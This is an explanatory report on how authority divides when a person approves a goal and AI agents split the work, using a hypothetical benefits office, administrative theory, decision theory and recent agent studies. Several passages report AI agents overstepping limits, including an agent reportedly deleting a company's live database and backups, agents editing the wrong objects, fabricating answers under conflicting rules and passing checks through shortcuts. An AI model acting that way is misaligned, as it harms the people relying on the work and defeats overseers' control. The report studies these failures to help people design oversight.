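# Where authority sits when a human approves a goal and AI agents divide the execution

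## From an approved goal to agents at work

In multi-agent delegation, a person approves a goal and AI agents work out the steps and carry them out. The person who authorises the goal is the approver, and all the agents act on that person's behalf. The coordinating agent, which engineers often call an orchestrator or a lead agent, receives the goal, splits it into subtasks, assigns them to other agents and combines their results. An agent that carries out a subtask it received from another agent is a subagent, and subagents often work at the same time.

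The approver decides on the goal and perhaps a plan. Many smaller decisions follow, and the agents make most of them without asking. Some are purely technical, but others determine who waits or who bears a risk, and the approver might well have had a view on those.

### Agents and tool calls

An AI agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and writes text in reply. The model can only write on its own, but it becomes an agent when other software connects it to tools, such as a web search, a file editor or an office's payment system. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that gives the tool's name and the necessary details, such as the number of the claim to look up. The surrounding software runs the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes another tool call or, if it has enough information,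 an answer. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a June 2025 account by engineers at the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

Nobody fixes the sequence of steps beforehand, because each result affects what comes next. Anthropic notes that one agent might search three sources and another ten from the same starting point, and both routes can be valid. The model also works only from its context window, the limited text it can take in at one time. Instructions, earlier messages and tool results all take up space in this window, so a long job can overflow it. This is one practical reason to split the job among several agents.

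### How one agent puts others to work

The research feature that Anthropic described in 2025 is an early documented case, and later products have kept its outline. A user asks a question. The lead agent plans its approach and saves the plan outside the context window, so that the plan survives if the text exceeds 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and the software cuts it off. It then creates subagents, usually three to five at a time, by starting another copy of a language model for each, with a fresh context window and a written brief. This brief is a handoff, the message by which one agent passes a subtask, with its context and limits, to another. Each subagent searches, assesses the results, searches again to fill gaps and returns its findings. The lead agent merges the findings and judges whether they suffice. If they don't, it refines its strategy or creates more subagents. At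 the end, a separate agent adds citations, and the user gets the report.

How well agents divide the work depends largely on the handoff, the instructions a lead agent gives each subagent. Anthropic's engineers at first let the lead agent write short handoffs, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The engineers concluded that a handoff needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. They also added rules on effort to the prompts (the agents' standing instructions), because early versions had created 50 subagents for simple questions. Under these rules, finding a simple fact called for one agent and three to ten tool calls, while complex research could take more than ten subagents. The developer therefore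 also helps decide how the work is divided, before any user sets a goal.

The main attraction of dividing work among agents is performance. On Anthropic's internal research tests, a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%, largely because the team processed more text. Multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about 4 times as many. At the time, Anthropic considered most programming less suitable than research for multi-agent systems, because fewer programming tasks can be done in parallel and agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time.

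That judgement soon became outdated. By June 2026, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code could write its own coordination scripts, run large numbers of agents in parallel and validate their results before presenting an answer (InfoQ, *Claude Code Adds Dynamic Workflows for Parallel Agent Coordination*, 2026). *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) described swarms of agents at Cursor, another maker of programming tools, building a web browser and the database software SQLite, both from scratch. According to Anthropic's *Code w/ Claude SF 2026 recap*, developers on its platform can let a lead agent delegate to specialists, each with its own model, prompt and tools. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced a beta for business customers of Claude projects, in which a user starts one conversation and Claude runs the work in parallel threads.

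Coordination has also become more flexible. The lead agent of 2025 had to wait for a whole batch of subagents to finish and couldn't redirect one midway. Claude Code now runs subagents in the background by default, and the agent that launched them can send corrections while they work.

### What each party sees

A subagent usually starts with very little of what the approver and the coordinating agent have discussed. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the current manual for the feature in Claude Code, it receives a prompt for its role, some details of its working environment, the handoff, and in most cases the project's file of standing instructions. It does not receive the earlier conversation or the files that the coordinating agent has already read. Claude writes the handoff, even when the user has picked the subagent by name. The exception is a fork, a kind of subagent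 that inherits the whole conversation.

The coordinating agent receives only a summary of a subagent's work. The searches, false starts and intermediate results stay in the subagent's own context window. Subagents can create subagents of their own, down to a fifth level, but only the summary from the top level reaches the main conversation. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes subagents as unable to talk to one another, although recent versions of the software let some of them exchange messages.

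The coordinating agent therefore has a partial view as well. In a Claude project, it sees what the threads report but not every step they take, according to Anthropic's *Claude がプロジェクトで進行中の作業を調整する*, the Japanese edition of the guide to the feature. The approver gets an overview pane showing which threads have finished, which work is ready for review and which threads are waiting for an answer. Claude Code also lets users open an individual subagent and read its transcript, but the design is meant to make this unnecessary. Anthropic lists as one drawback of a subagent that it "adds a layer of indirection between the developer and the work".

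The coordinating agent condenses the approver's wishes into handoffs for the subagents. The subagents condense their work into summaries, which the coordinating agent condenses again for the approver. Each time, the agent that writes the shorter version selects what to leave out.

### Checkpoints and the trace

A person can usually step in at four points: the goal, the plan, permission prompts during the run, and the final review.

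The approver writes or accepts the goal before any work begins. Many systems can then offer a plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, for example, the agent only reads and explores before it presents its plan.

When an agent reaches a tool call that needs the user's consent, a permission prompt appears. In Claude Code, the prompt names the subagent, and the user can refuse that one call without stopping the subagent. Anthropic does not let a message from another agent count as the user's approval. Users can loosen these controls by accepting all file edits in advance, leaving the checking to an automatic classifier, or skipping nearly all prompts. Anthropic also suggests that users can send a batch of tasks in a Claude project, tell Claude to start without asking for confirmation, and walk away.

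A permission prompt concerns a single action, such as running a command or changing a file. It is poorly suited to an open question, such as which of two claimants should come first, and Claude Code doesn't give subagents the tool for asking the user such questions. A subagent in doubt has to choose for itself or report the doubt to the coordinating agent, which can raise it with the user. An agent escalates when it returns to the approver with a question or a request for a decision. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, part of a report by the research community on multi-agent systems, that repeated requests for approval burden people, and that escalation does little good when the person lacks the context, time or expertise to answer.

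The final review comes when the work is done. In programming, this is often a review of a pull request, a set of proposed changes that someone examines before they go into the main code. Software now does part of this review too. With Anthropic's outcomes feature, developers describe a good result, and a separate grader sends the agent back to revise until the result meets that standard. Human reviewers still notice things that automatic checks miss. People testing the 2025 research feature saw that the early agents consistently chose content farms, pages written to rank high in search engines, over academic papers and other authoritative sources that ranked lower. No user had asked for that preference, and the engineers corrected it with new instructions on source quality.

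A trace is the stored record of a run's messages, handoffs, tool calls and results. It lets people find out afterwards what happened but, unlike a checkpoint, doesn't stop the agents. When users of the research feature complained that agents were "not finding obvious information", Anthropic's engineers couldn't tell whether the queries, the sources or the tools were to blame until they added full tracing. Claude Code keeps a separate transcript for each subagent and deletes it after 30 days unless the user changes the setting.

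### The benefits office

People who delegate the steps normally keep the goal. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, a study of AI in supply chains, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) adapt earlier autonomy scales into one on which the goal belongs to the human at every level. The main responsibility for turning the goal into action shifts from level to level. At the lowest level the agents only execute. Higher up they also form the tasks, then break the goal into parts, and at the top they interpret what the goal means. The scale classifies systems but does not establish how much the human owner of a goal controls in practice. Mirsky and colleagues observe that the allocation of authority within long workflows is often much less explicit than the outcome the user requested. In their example, a user asks a personal assistant only to organise a busy week, and the assistant may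 be free to move a routine appointment but not to cancel an important meeting.

In an invented case with higher stakes, the director of a public benefits office approves the goal "clear the backlog of 10,000 claims as fast as possible without paying fraudulent ones". A coordinating agent writes a short plan, the director reads and accepts it, and the agent divides the work among eight subagents. They can read the claim files, compare them with other records, write to claimants, and pay, refuse or set aside a claim. Some run on a stronger and more expensive model than the others. At the end, the director receives a summary with the number of claims cleared.

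The goal leaves at least these choices open:

- The order of the claims. The subagents could start with the oldest, with the quickest to process, or with those from people in the greatest need.
- The thresholds. Someone or something has to fix how much suspicion is enough to hold a claim back, and how much evidence is enough to pay it.
- What counts as cleared. A payment or a refusal surely does, but a letter asking the claimant for a missing document might count as well.
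- Which claims get the stronger model and which get the cheaper one.

A choice is value-laden if equally informed people could disagree about it because they weigh interests or risks differently. Working through a backlog of benefit claims involves many such choices. The director has formal authority over all of them, which is the recognised right to decide. Real authority is effective control over the decision, whoever holds that right. When the eight subagents start work, the director has approved one sentence and a short plan, and the agents will act on thousands of claims before the summary arrives. Does approving the goal give the director real authority over the choices the agents make in that time?

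## What approving a goal decides and what it leaves open

The director's control over those choices depends partly on what kind of choices they are. If the goal already contains every judgement about what matters, the agents only have to work out how to reach it, and the director loses little by leaving them alone. Scholars of government have long argued about this, because a legislature that passes a law and leaves an agency to carry it out is in much the same position.

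### Approving the ends

On one view, approving the ends is enough. Arkush, writing in the *Wake Forest Law Review*, describes the earliest American model of administrative law, which treated the agency as a "transmission belt" with no discretion. The legislature made the policy, and the administrator applied it to particular facts. Early scholars of public administration similarly idealized the neutral official who does the work expertly and stays out of politics. Arkush points out that the model ran into trouble at once because agencies also write rules, which is very close to legislating. Not everyone accepted the ideal of the neutral official, either. According to Emerson (2015), the Progressive thinkers who first argued for an American administrative state expected administrators to resolve important value questions in consultation with the people affected.

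Herbert Simon drew the distinction more carefully in *Administrative Behavior* (1947). According to Simonsen's *Herbert A. Simon* (1994), he held that every decision rests on value premises about what ought to be and factual premises about what is, even when the facts are guesses. For the foreman of a public park, the values are standards of appearance, cleanliness and recreation set by the legislature and society, and the facts are budgets, work methods and unit costs. This division appeals to someone who delegates to AI agents because the agents may know far more than the director about processing claims, so they could supply the facts while the director supplies the values.

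But Simon's division applies to premises, and a single decision usually contains both kinds. He also warned that a chain of means and ends does not cleanly separate fact from value, since an end at one level is a means at the level above. Clearing a backlog, for example, is a means of getting people the money they are owed. Simon preferred to describe a decision as listing the alternatives, working out the consequences of each and comparing those consequences, and the comparison always requires values. His criterion of efficiency is to choose, at equal cost, the alternative that attains more of the organisation's objectives. He conceded that it "neither solves nor avoids" the problem of comparing one value with another.

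The director's goal has this problem. It contains two values, speed and the avoidance of fraud, but no rule for trading one against the other. Suppose an extra check would add two weeks and catch 30 more fraudulent claims. An agent couldn't decide whether to run it from knowledge of claims alone, however much it had. *Simon and Knight* (Spender, 2024) opens with a passage making this point, that reasoning can begin only once there is a set of "should's" as well as a set of "is's". If the approver doesn't supply the "should", the agent will get one from somewhere else, such as the developer's standing instructions or a tendency the model picked up in training.

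The director didn't necessarily accept all this by accepting the goal. *Science and Values of Administration* (1960) identifies that assumption in any applied science of administration, which postulates a value and supposes that the actor also accepts every further value that new situations bring in. The director has read only one sentence and a short plan, and most of those situations haven't come up yet.

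### Ends that take shape with the means

The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) thought that people do not fully settle their ends until they look at the means. In an essay printed in 1964, he distinguishes the end as an actual outcome from the "end-in-view", the idea of the outcome that someone has while acting. For example, a man's idea of the house he will build directs the building work, and he can revise the idea as he learns what the work involves.

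The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* illustrates this with a woman who likes ice cream but discovers it gives her a stomach ache. She could give it up, take pills or look for a lactose-free kind. She imagines the consequences of each and settles on the lactose-free kind, which tastes as good and spares her the bother of pills. She now has a new aim, which she will test by acting on it and seeing whether she likes the result.

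The director might go through something similar. After a week, the fastest claims to process might turn out to come from people with one employer and one address, while people with irregular work wait longest. The director might then want a different goal, such as that nobody waits more than 60 days. Delegation makes this learning harder, because the agents see how the means turn out, while the director decides the goal. If the agents never report what they have seen, the director will not see a reason to change it.

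Critics of Dewey reply that he confuses a goal with the plan for reaching it. A person who changes their diet still wants to be healthy. In that sense, the director's broad aim, to pay honest people promptly, may well survive the whole run. But eight subagents cannot work from an aim that broad. They need a more definite version, which keeps changing with the means. In a passage that McDonald quotes, Dewey also says that the care people give to the means shows how much they really value an end, whatever they profess.

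Henry Richardson, a philosopher of practical reasoning, applied similar ideas to government. *The Stupidity of the Cost-Benefit Standard* (2000) argues that intelligent deliberation requires being willing and able to revise one's aims as new information comes in, and that cost-benefit analysis therefore can't serve as a general standard of public choice. *Democratic Autonomy* (2003) argues that legislatures leave agencies more than narrow technical questions. Agencies also specify ends, meaning that they settle more exactly what would count as achieving them. The director's instruction not to pay fraudulent claims needs specifying too, because the approved sentence doesn't settle whether someone who forgot to report a week's work committed fraud or made a mistake.

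Richardson worries that officials who specify ends hold power that citizens never gave them. Following the philosopher Philip Pettit, he holds that people should be free from domination, which is roughly anyone's power to interfere with them arbitrarily. Even a wise and just elite dominates people if nothing constrains it, because they then depend on its goodwill. Estlund (2005), in *What's So Rickety?*, doubts that this argument establishes much. He asks why people should have a right to participate if public participation doesn't improve decisions. He adds that a right to make one's own mistakes can't justify collective decisions, since the harm often falls on people who did not agree to them.

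Estlund's objection matters for the benefits office because claimants, not the director, bear most of the harm from a bad rule, so the director can't claim the choice as a private freedom. A better reason to put the choice to the director, even when an agent would probably choose just as well, is that the director holds a public office, has to give reasons and can lose the job.

Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) argues that people who deal directly with the public, such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers, make policy when they apply general rules to individual cases. *When Execution Is No Longer Human* (Dong, 2026) takes from Lipsky the point that those closest to the work inevitably exercise discretion. Subagents are now in that position, and they may be more uniform than a human workforce. Eight caseworkers will probably differ over what looks suspicious,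 and some of their quirks will cancel out, but eight copies of one model may share a quirk and apply it to thousands of claims.

Dong adds that discretion in an AI system partly belongs to whoever configures it, and calls this "architectural power". In Dong's example, a company's research agent helps decide which candidate drugs advance. Scientists want novelty, the finance department wants weak projects to end early, and the compliance team wants stronger evidence. Whoever sets the agent's instructions, tools, memory and evaluation criteria influences which drugs advance, and that person may rank low in the organisation. So when the director leaves a choice open, a supplier or the office's own IT team might end up making it through the way they configured the agent.

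### The cost of being wrong

Even a finding of fact can contain a value judgement. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that no evidence completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists must decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we would want much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

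This is a problem for anyone who wants to leave factual questions to agents and keep the value judgments for themselves. "This claim is fraudulent" is a factual premise in Simon's sense. But a subagent that accepts it and stops the payment has also taken a position on how much suspicion justifies stopping it, and therefore on how bad it is to leave an honest person without money.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide. In his example, a doctor wants to inoculate a child and a vet wants to inoculate a pet monkey from a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. The evidence might be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so no single verdict on the batch can be right for both. If the scientist tells the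 doctor and the vet the probability that the batch is free of live virus, each can weigh it against what is at stake.

Jeffrey used the standard rule of rational choice, which is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and take the action with the best total. For the benefits office, let *p* be the probability that a claim is fraudulent, *F* the harm of paying a fraudulent claim and *D* the harm of holding back an honest one. Holding the claim back is better when *pF* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*, which is the same as

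*p* > *D* / (*D* + *F*).

If paying a fraudulent claim is nine times as bad as delaying an honest person, the office should hold any claim with a probability of fraud above 10%. If the two are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. If delay is three times as bad as paying a fraudulent claim, perhaps because the claimants have no savings, the cut-off is 75%. The office should therefore hold a claim with a 20% probability of fraud in the first case and pay it in the other two.

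Jeffrey's advice would be hard for the agents to follow. Their probabilities would have to be well calibrated, so that about one in five of the claims marked 20% were fraudulent. Subagents would have to report these probabilities to the coordinating agent, but their summaries are more likely to give a verdict such as "no sign of fraud", which already applies a cut-off. The agents would also have to judge separately whether a probability justifies each possible action, since 20% may be enough to send a letter asking for a payslip but not to refuse the claim.

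Finally, the agents would have to stop before acting, or act on a probability cut-off the director had chosen. The director can't rule on 10,000 probabilities one by one but can set one cut-off for each kind of action. Jeffrey's paper allows this, since the scientist may also make a separate decision for each use of a hypothesis, depending on what is at stake.

Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 20% accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 20%, and that accepting this hypothesis also requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view and admitted that these difficulties might be fatal.

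Philosophers still dispute how far Rudner's argument holds for science. Some critics distinguish deciding what to believe from deciding what to do, and say that only the second requires values. That distinction does little to exempt an agent that pays and refuses claims, because it is deciding what to do. Rudner's regress also arises in the agents' work. Before a subagent arrives at 20%, it has decided that a name in the tax records belongs to the claimant and that three searches were enough. It can't send every such decision back to the director. I think Jeffrey's advice is still worth following for the cut-offs that trigger a payment, a delay or a refusal, because those are few and have large effects. Some smaller judgements will stay with the agents whatever the director does.

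### How often the approver really decides

Suppose the director keeps the right to overrule the agents on everything. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) modeled how much that right is worth. This report uses the terms "formal authority" and "real authority" as they do.

In the model, a principal (here the approver) and an agent choose among at least three projects. The projects look identical until someone investigates, and some are bad enough that neither party wants to pick blindly. The approver becomes informed with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*, and each can raise that probability with more effort. An informed approver picks the project she likes best. If she is uninformed and the agent is informed, the agent proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because she expects it to be worth something and knows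 of no better project. If neither is informed, they do nothing.

The approver's choice therefore prevails with probability *E*, and the agent's with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. Suppose the director looks properly into one open choice in twenty, so that *E* = 0.05, and the agents learn what they need in nine cases out of ten, so that *e* = 0.9. The agents then decide in 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5% of cases and the director in 5%. In the remaining 9.5%, neither is informed. In the model, nothing happens in those cases, but a real agent with instructions to finish the job may guess.

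Aghion and Tirole also consider an approver who gives the right away. An informed agent then always gets his way, and the approver's preference counts only when she is informed and he isn't. With the same probabilities, the two arrangements compare as follows:

| Whose choice prevails | Director keeps the right to overrule | Director gives it away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agents' | 85.5% | 90% |
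| The director's | 5% | 0.5% |
| Nobody is informed | 9.5% | 9.5% |

Keeping the right changes the result only when both sides are informed, which happens in 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5% of cases. The director may have even less control than this suggests, because the model's agent has to bring each proposal to the approver, while the subagents in the benefits office can pay or refuse a claim without proposing it to anyone.

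Aligned interests shift real authority to the agent. Let *B* be the value of the approver's favourite project to her, and let α be the fraction of *B* she can expect from the agent's favourite. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she can expect *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*. Paying more attention raises *E*, which is worth (1 − α*e*)*B* to her per unit of probability. With *e* = 0.9, this is 0.55*B* if α is one half and only 0.1*B* if α is 1. An approver who trusts the agent therefore has less reason to look, so *E* falls and the agent decides more often. A more capable agent has the same effect, because a higher *e* also reduces the value of looking.

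A large span of control, meaning many agents under one superior, leaves each agent to decide a larger share of choices because the approver divides her attention among them. In the model, the burden of attention depends on the total she gives to all her agents. If α and *e* stay the same, she stops at the same total however many agents she has, so each gets less. A director who would look into 40% of a single agent's choices would look into 5% of the choices of each of eight agents. With *e* at 0.9, the share of choices that each agent decides rises from 54% to 85.5%, even if the director never gets tired or careless.

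Urgency also moves authority to the agents. Aghion and Tirole show that an approver investigates less when a decision can't wait, and may approve without checking at all if she trusts the agent enough. The director moved some authority to the agents just by asking for the backlog to be cleared "as fast as possible".

In a human organisation, a boss who is too busy to interfere gets more initiative from employees, because those who expect to be overruled put less effort into finding good projects. Aghion and Tirole find that the best size for a firm always leaves the boss somewhat overloaded. The result depends on employees getting a private benefit from having their own way. There is no obvious reason to think a language model searches the files harder when nobody is going to check, so the director saves time by not checking but probably doesn't gain any initiative.

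The shift is harmless when the agents would choose much as the director would, or when little depends on the difference. With the probabilities above, the director can expect 90.5% of the best possible value if α is 1, and about 48% if α is one half. But the director has to estimate α, and a director who rarely checks has little evidence for that estimate. α also measures value to the approver only, so agents that share a director's wish for an impressive total could be perfectly aligned with that director and still leave the most complicated claimants until last.

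In Aghion and Tirole's model, an approver can keep some control without investigating everything. If one of the projects would harm her, she can refuse to approve anything until the agent shows that his proposal isn't that one. He needs what they call hard information, which she can verify once she has it, because soft information is only a suggestion. A sentence in the final summary saying that no urgent claims were delayed is soft, whereas a list of urgent claims with application and payment dates from the office's own records is much harder. A superior can also build a reputation for stepping in on important matters and knowingly leave the others alone, which Aghion and Tirole distinguish from rubber-stamping. To do this, the director needs some way to tell which matters are important.

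### Testing whether a choice belongs to the approver

An approver's silence is a poor guide to who should decide. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a 2026 workshop paper, makes authorisation and bounded scope two of five conditions for legitimate delegation, and counts it as a failure when an agent's authority comes only from default settings or broad consent. The arguments above suggest asking three questions about any choice that the goal leaves open:

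- **Could equally informed people differ?** Imagine two competent people in the director's job who agree on all the facts and forecasts. If they would still choose differently, the choice is value-laden. If better information would bring them together, it is technical and the agents can make it.
- **Has someone with the right to decide already settled it?** A law, an office rule or an instruction from the director may pick out one option. The agents should then follow it. A general phrase that fits several options doesn't settle anything.
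- **What depends on it, and for whom?** This includes how many people it affects, how much they could lose and whether anyone can undo it later.

A value-laden choice that nobody has settled belongs to the approver, unless so little depends on it that asking would be a waste of time. In that case the agent can choose and make a note of it. For the benefits office, the answers might look like this:

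| Open choice | Could informed people differ? | Already settled? | What depends on it | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which document in a file to read first | No | No | A few seconds | Agents |
| The greeting in a letter | Yes | No | Very little | Agents |
| Which claims come first | Yes | No | Who waits for weeks | Director |
| How much suspicion holds a claim back | Yes | No | Honest people's income and public money | Director |
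| Whether a letter asking for a document clears a claim | Yes | No | Whether the total hides people who are still waiting | Director |
| Which claims get the cheaper model | Only if it makes more mistakes | No | Who bears the extra mistakes | Agents if tests show equal accuracy, otherwise the director |

The third question should be about the rule, not the single case. Delaying one claim by a day hardly matters, but a rule that delays 5,000 claims by a day adds 5,000 days of waiting in total. Asking about the rule also keeps the director's workload manageable, since one answer covers every claim of that kind.

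The test still leaves the agents some discretion, because somebody has to apply it. If the coordinating agent applies it and wrongly labels the order of claims as technical, the director may never learn that there was a choice. When in doubt, the agent would do better to leave the choice to the director and say who gains and who loses under each option.

Some choices will turn out to be beyond the director's authority as well. Emerson proposes that courts defer to an agency on a major question if the agency settled it through a deliberative process, such as inviting public comment on a draft rule, and properly addressed the political and economic issues. If the director would have to consult the public before reordering claims by hand, approving a goal for AI agents doesn't remove that duty.

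## Writing the approval

The director can settle most of these choices before the agents start by writing a better approval. It has to be short enough for the director to think about every line, yet exact enough for agents that have no information about the office beyond what they read. Generals have a similar problem when they send officers into situations that nobody can foresee, and armies have worked on it for about two centuries.

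### Stating the intent and leaving the method

In mission command, a commander states what to achieve and why, and subordinates work out how. The practice grew out of reforms in the Prussian army after Napoleon defeated it at Jena. The reformers realised that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. The German army wrote mission command into its regulations in 1888.

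Under the U.S. Army's manual on mission command, *ADP 6-0* (2019), commanders personally write a statement of intent no longer than a short paragraph. It can give the operation's purpose, key tasks and end state, meaning the conditions that should exist when the operation ends. Soldiers two levels down should find the statement easy to remember.

The manual includes an example from the American Civil War. In April 1864, General Ulysses S. Grant told General William T. Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's army, push as far as he could into enemy country and damage its war resources. He left Sherman "free to execute it in your own way" but asked to see a plan as early as possible. Sherman replied within days and promised, among other things, to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant. Grant could see from this that Sherman understood how his campaign fitted into the larger one.

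Commanders who leave the method open still keep some decisions. The U.S. Army tells them to identify the decisions only they can make, and to consider tighter control where the law or ethics are unclear or trust is low. The right amount of detail can vary within one operation. An air assault needs precise timing for the flight and landing, but much less precision for the ground manoeuvre that follows. An American regulation of 1905 said that an order should cover whatever subordinates have no authority to decide for themselves, "but nothing more".

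Mission command relies on seven conditions: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, a clear intent, orders that specify results rather than methods, disciplined initiative and a willingness to accept risk. Trust and understanding take a long time to build. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* adds that everyone from squad leaders to senior officers must share an ethos and a tactical framework.

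AI agents meet these conditions only in part. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an assessment in which machines can meet the conditions of competence and risk acceptance. Four others are rated "yes and no", depending on the situation, and machines cannot meet the last, mutual trust. A commander can gain confidence in how a machine behaves, but the machine doesn't trust the commander in return. Agents also lack the years of shared training that an officer uses to fill the gaps in a one-paragraph intent. A subagent has only its model's general training and the handoff, so the approver has to write down some things that a commander could leave unsaid.

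Even armies struggle to practise mission command. While the U.S. Army was revising its manual, Joint Base Langley-Eustis quoted General Townsend as saying that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere". Nor can anyone fully separate the method from the ends. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* objects that mission command becomes "a rather empty concept" if superiors delegate only the execution. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), an agent gains decision rights just by choosing which sources to query, because that choice determines what information the commander has. In the benefits office, an agent that picks which records to compare partly decides who looks suspicious.

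### What to fix before work starts

An approval for AI agents should state the goal, the order of priority when aims conflict, the hard limits, the reserved actions, what counts as done, and which kinds of choice must come back to the approver. A hard limit rules something out altogether, whereas the agents may take a reserved action once the approver has separately agreed to it. The approver can write too little or too much about any of the six items.

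An agent without a clear goal often fails to finish, which the approver will at least notice. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 computer tasks, such as setting access permissions or transcribing audio. Each task came in a complete version and six others in which the goal, the background information or the limits were vague or missing. Agents completed 77% of runs with full instructions, 25.9% with a vague goal and 13.8% with no goal.

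An agent that finishes the job on the wrong thing is harder to notice. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, wrote 32 versions of each of 69 software maintenance instructions, from fully explicit to very vague. Depending on the agent and model, 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted crossed a boundary, because the agent changed the wrong object or did more than the job required. The main cause of wrong targets was phrases that could refer to several objects, such as "the old one". The researchers had switched off permission prompts, so these figures describe agents working without a human check. The director should therefore specify exactly which 10,000 claims the goal covers. But a goal that also prescribes every step wastes what the agents know about processing claims, and they may keep following steps that no longer make sense.

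If the approver gives no order of priority, the agents choose one, possibly without mentioning it. *SkillFusion* (2026) cites a finding that even strong models often comply with only part of a set of conflicting instructions and don't point out the conflict. A strict ranking can be just as bad. If preventing fraud always came before speed, the agents could never pay a claim while one more check might still catch something. A cut-off for each kind of action avoids this, because it fixes how much of one aim to give up for the other.

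Missing limits are especially dangerous because the work still looks finished. When Huang and colleagues left the limits out, agents completed 77.5% of runs but kept within the intended limits in only 4.7%, and no run did both. The test was harsh because nobody had told the agents the limits, but approvers who forget to state a limit put their agents in the same position. Stating the limits vaguely raised compliance to 46.6%. The agents seldom asked questions, and Huang and colleagues estimate that fully answering the ones they did ask would have raised compliance only to 9.4% when limits were missing. The researchers advise users to state first what an agent may do and which data it may use.

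Long lists of limits cause other problems. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports that models no longer reliably meet all their constraints once there are about five or six. That study used only constraints that a program can check, so the number may differ for a rule about treating claimants fairly. Limits can also contradict each other, which *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026) links to fabricated answers. It describes a bank's agent that had to help every customer, stay in character, hide its rules and withhold billing data until the customer had passed a security check. At some points, no honest reply could satisfy all four. An approval should therefore let an agent stop and report when it can't keep every limit.

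More detail is sometimes better, however. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared programming instructions with different amounts of detail. Violations of conditions that must always hold fell from 92.7% to 31.5% when the instructions spelled out every rule of behaviour, but light structure alone was not enough. A sensible compromise is to put a few exact limits in the approval and the rules specific to each subtask in its handoff.

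Reserved actions matter most where a mistake is hard to undo. In 2026, an agent working for the software company PocketOS reportedly deleted the company's live database and its backups during a task in a test environment, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them. Ji and colleagues attribute this to an instruction that didn't confine the agent to the test environment. In their own experiment, signs that an action would affect a shared live system barely made agents less likely to act. The approver should therefore name each reserved action instead of expecting agents to infer it from the stakes, and the agents' permissions should block it as well. But if too many actions are reserved, people may get so many requests that they stop reading them. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, though many of those requests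 were probably harmless.

Without a definition of done, agents may pick whichever one is easiest to meet. They may also look for the easiest route if the definition is too narrow. The study of multiple constraints found that models sometimes passed its checks with mechanical shortcuts that exploited gaps in how the researchers had specified the constraints. A target of 10,000 closed files would leave a similar gap at the benefits office. The director would do better to define done by what has happened to the claimant, such as having received the money.

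Finally, the approver should state which kinds of choice agents must refer back, because agents don't ask often. Huang and colleagues used four programs to run the models. When instructions were incomplete, agents asked for clarification in about 9% to 11% of runs with three of the programs and in 26.6% with the fourth. If agents referred every choice back, though, the director would be doing their work. The U.S. Army tells subordinates to act within the commander's intent when they are unsure whether to ask or to seize a fleeting opportunity. Opportunities rarely pass that fast in a benefits office, so its agents can ask about one group of claims and carry on with the rest.

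### When the approver would rather not know

A director may leave these things out for lack of time, but a vague goal can also be convenient. If nobody defines "cleared", the director can report an impressive total without having decided to count people who are still waiting.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, a study in *Nature*, tested whether people cheat more when they can leave the details to a machine. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen, and for each roll they earned the reported number in cents. The rolls added up to 35, so honest reports earned 35 cents and ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others delegated the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways:

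- **Rules.** They specified what the program should report for each number on the die.
- **Training data.** They chose one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, sometimes inflated or always six.
- **A goal.** They set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
| --- | --- |
| Themselves | 95% |
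| Through rules | About 75% |
| Through training data | About 50% |
| Through a goal | About 15% |

The first experiment had 597 participants and required those in the delegation groups to delegate. The second had 801 and made delegation optional. About half of those given the option delegated, and their results were very similar to those of the first experiment. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, reports that 12% to 16% of participants who delegated by setting a goal were honest.

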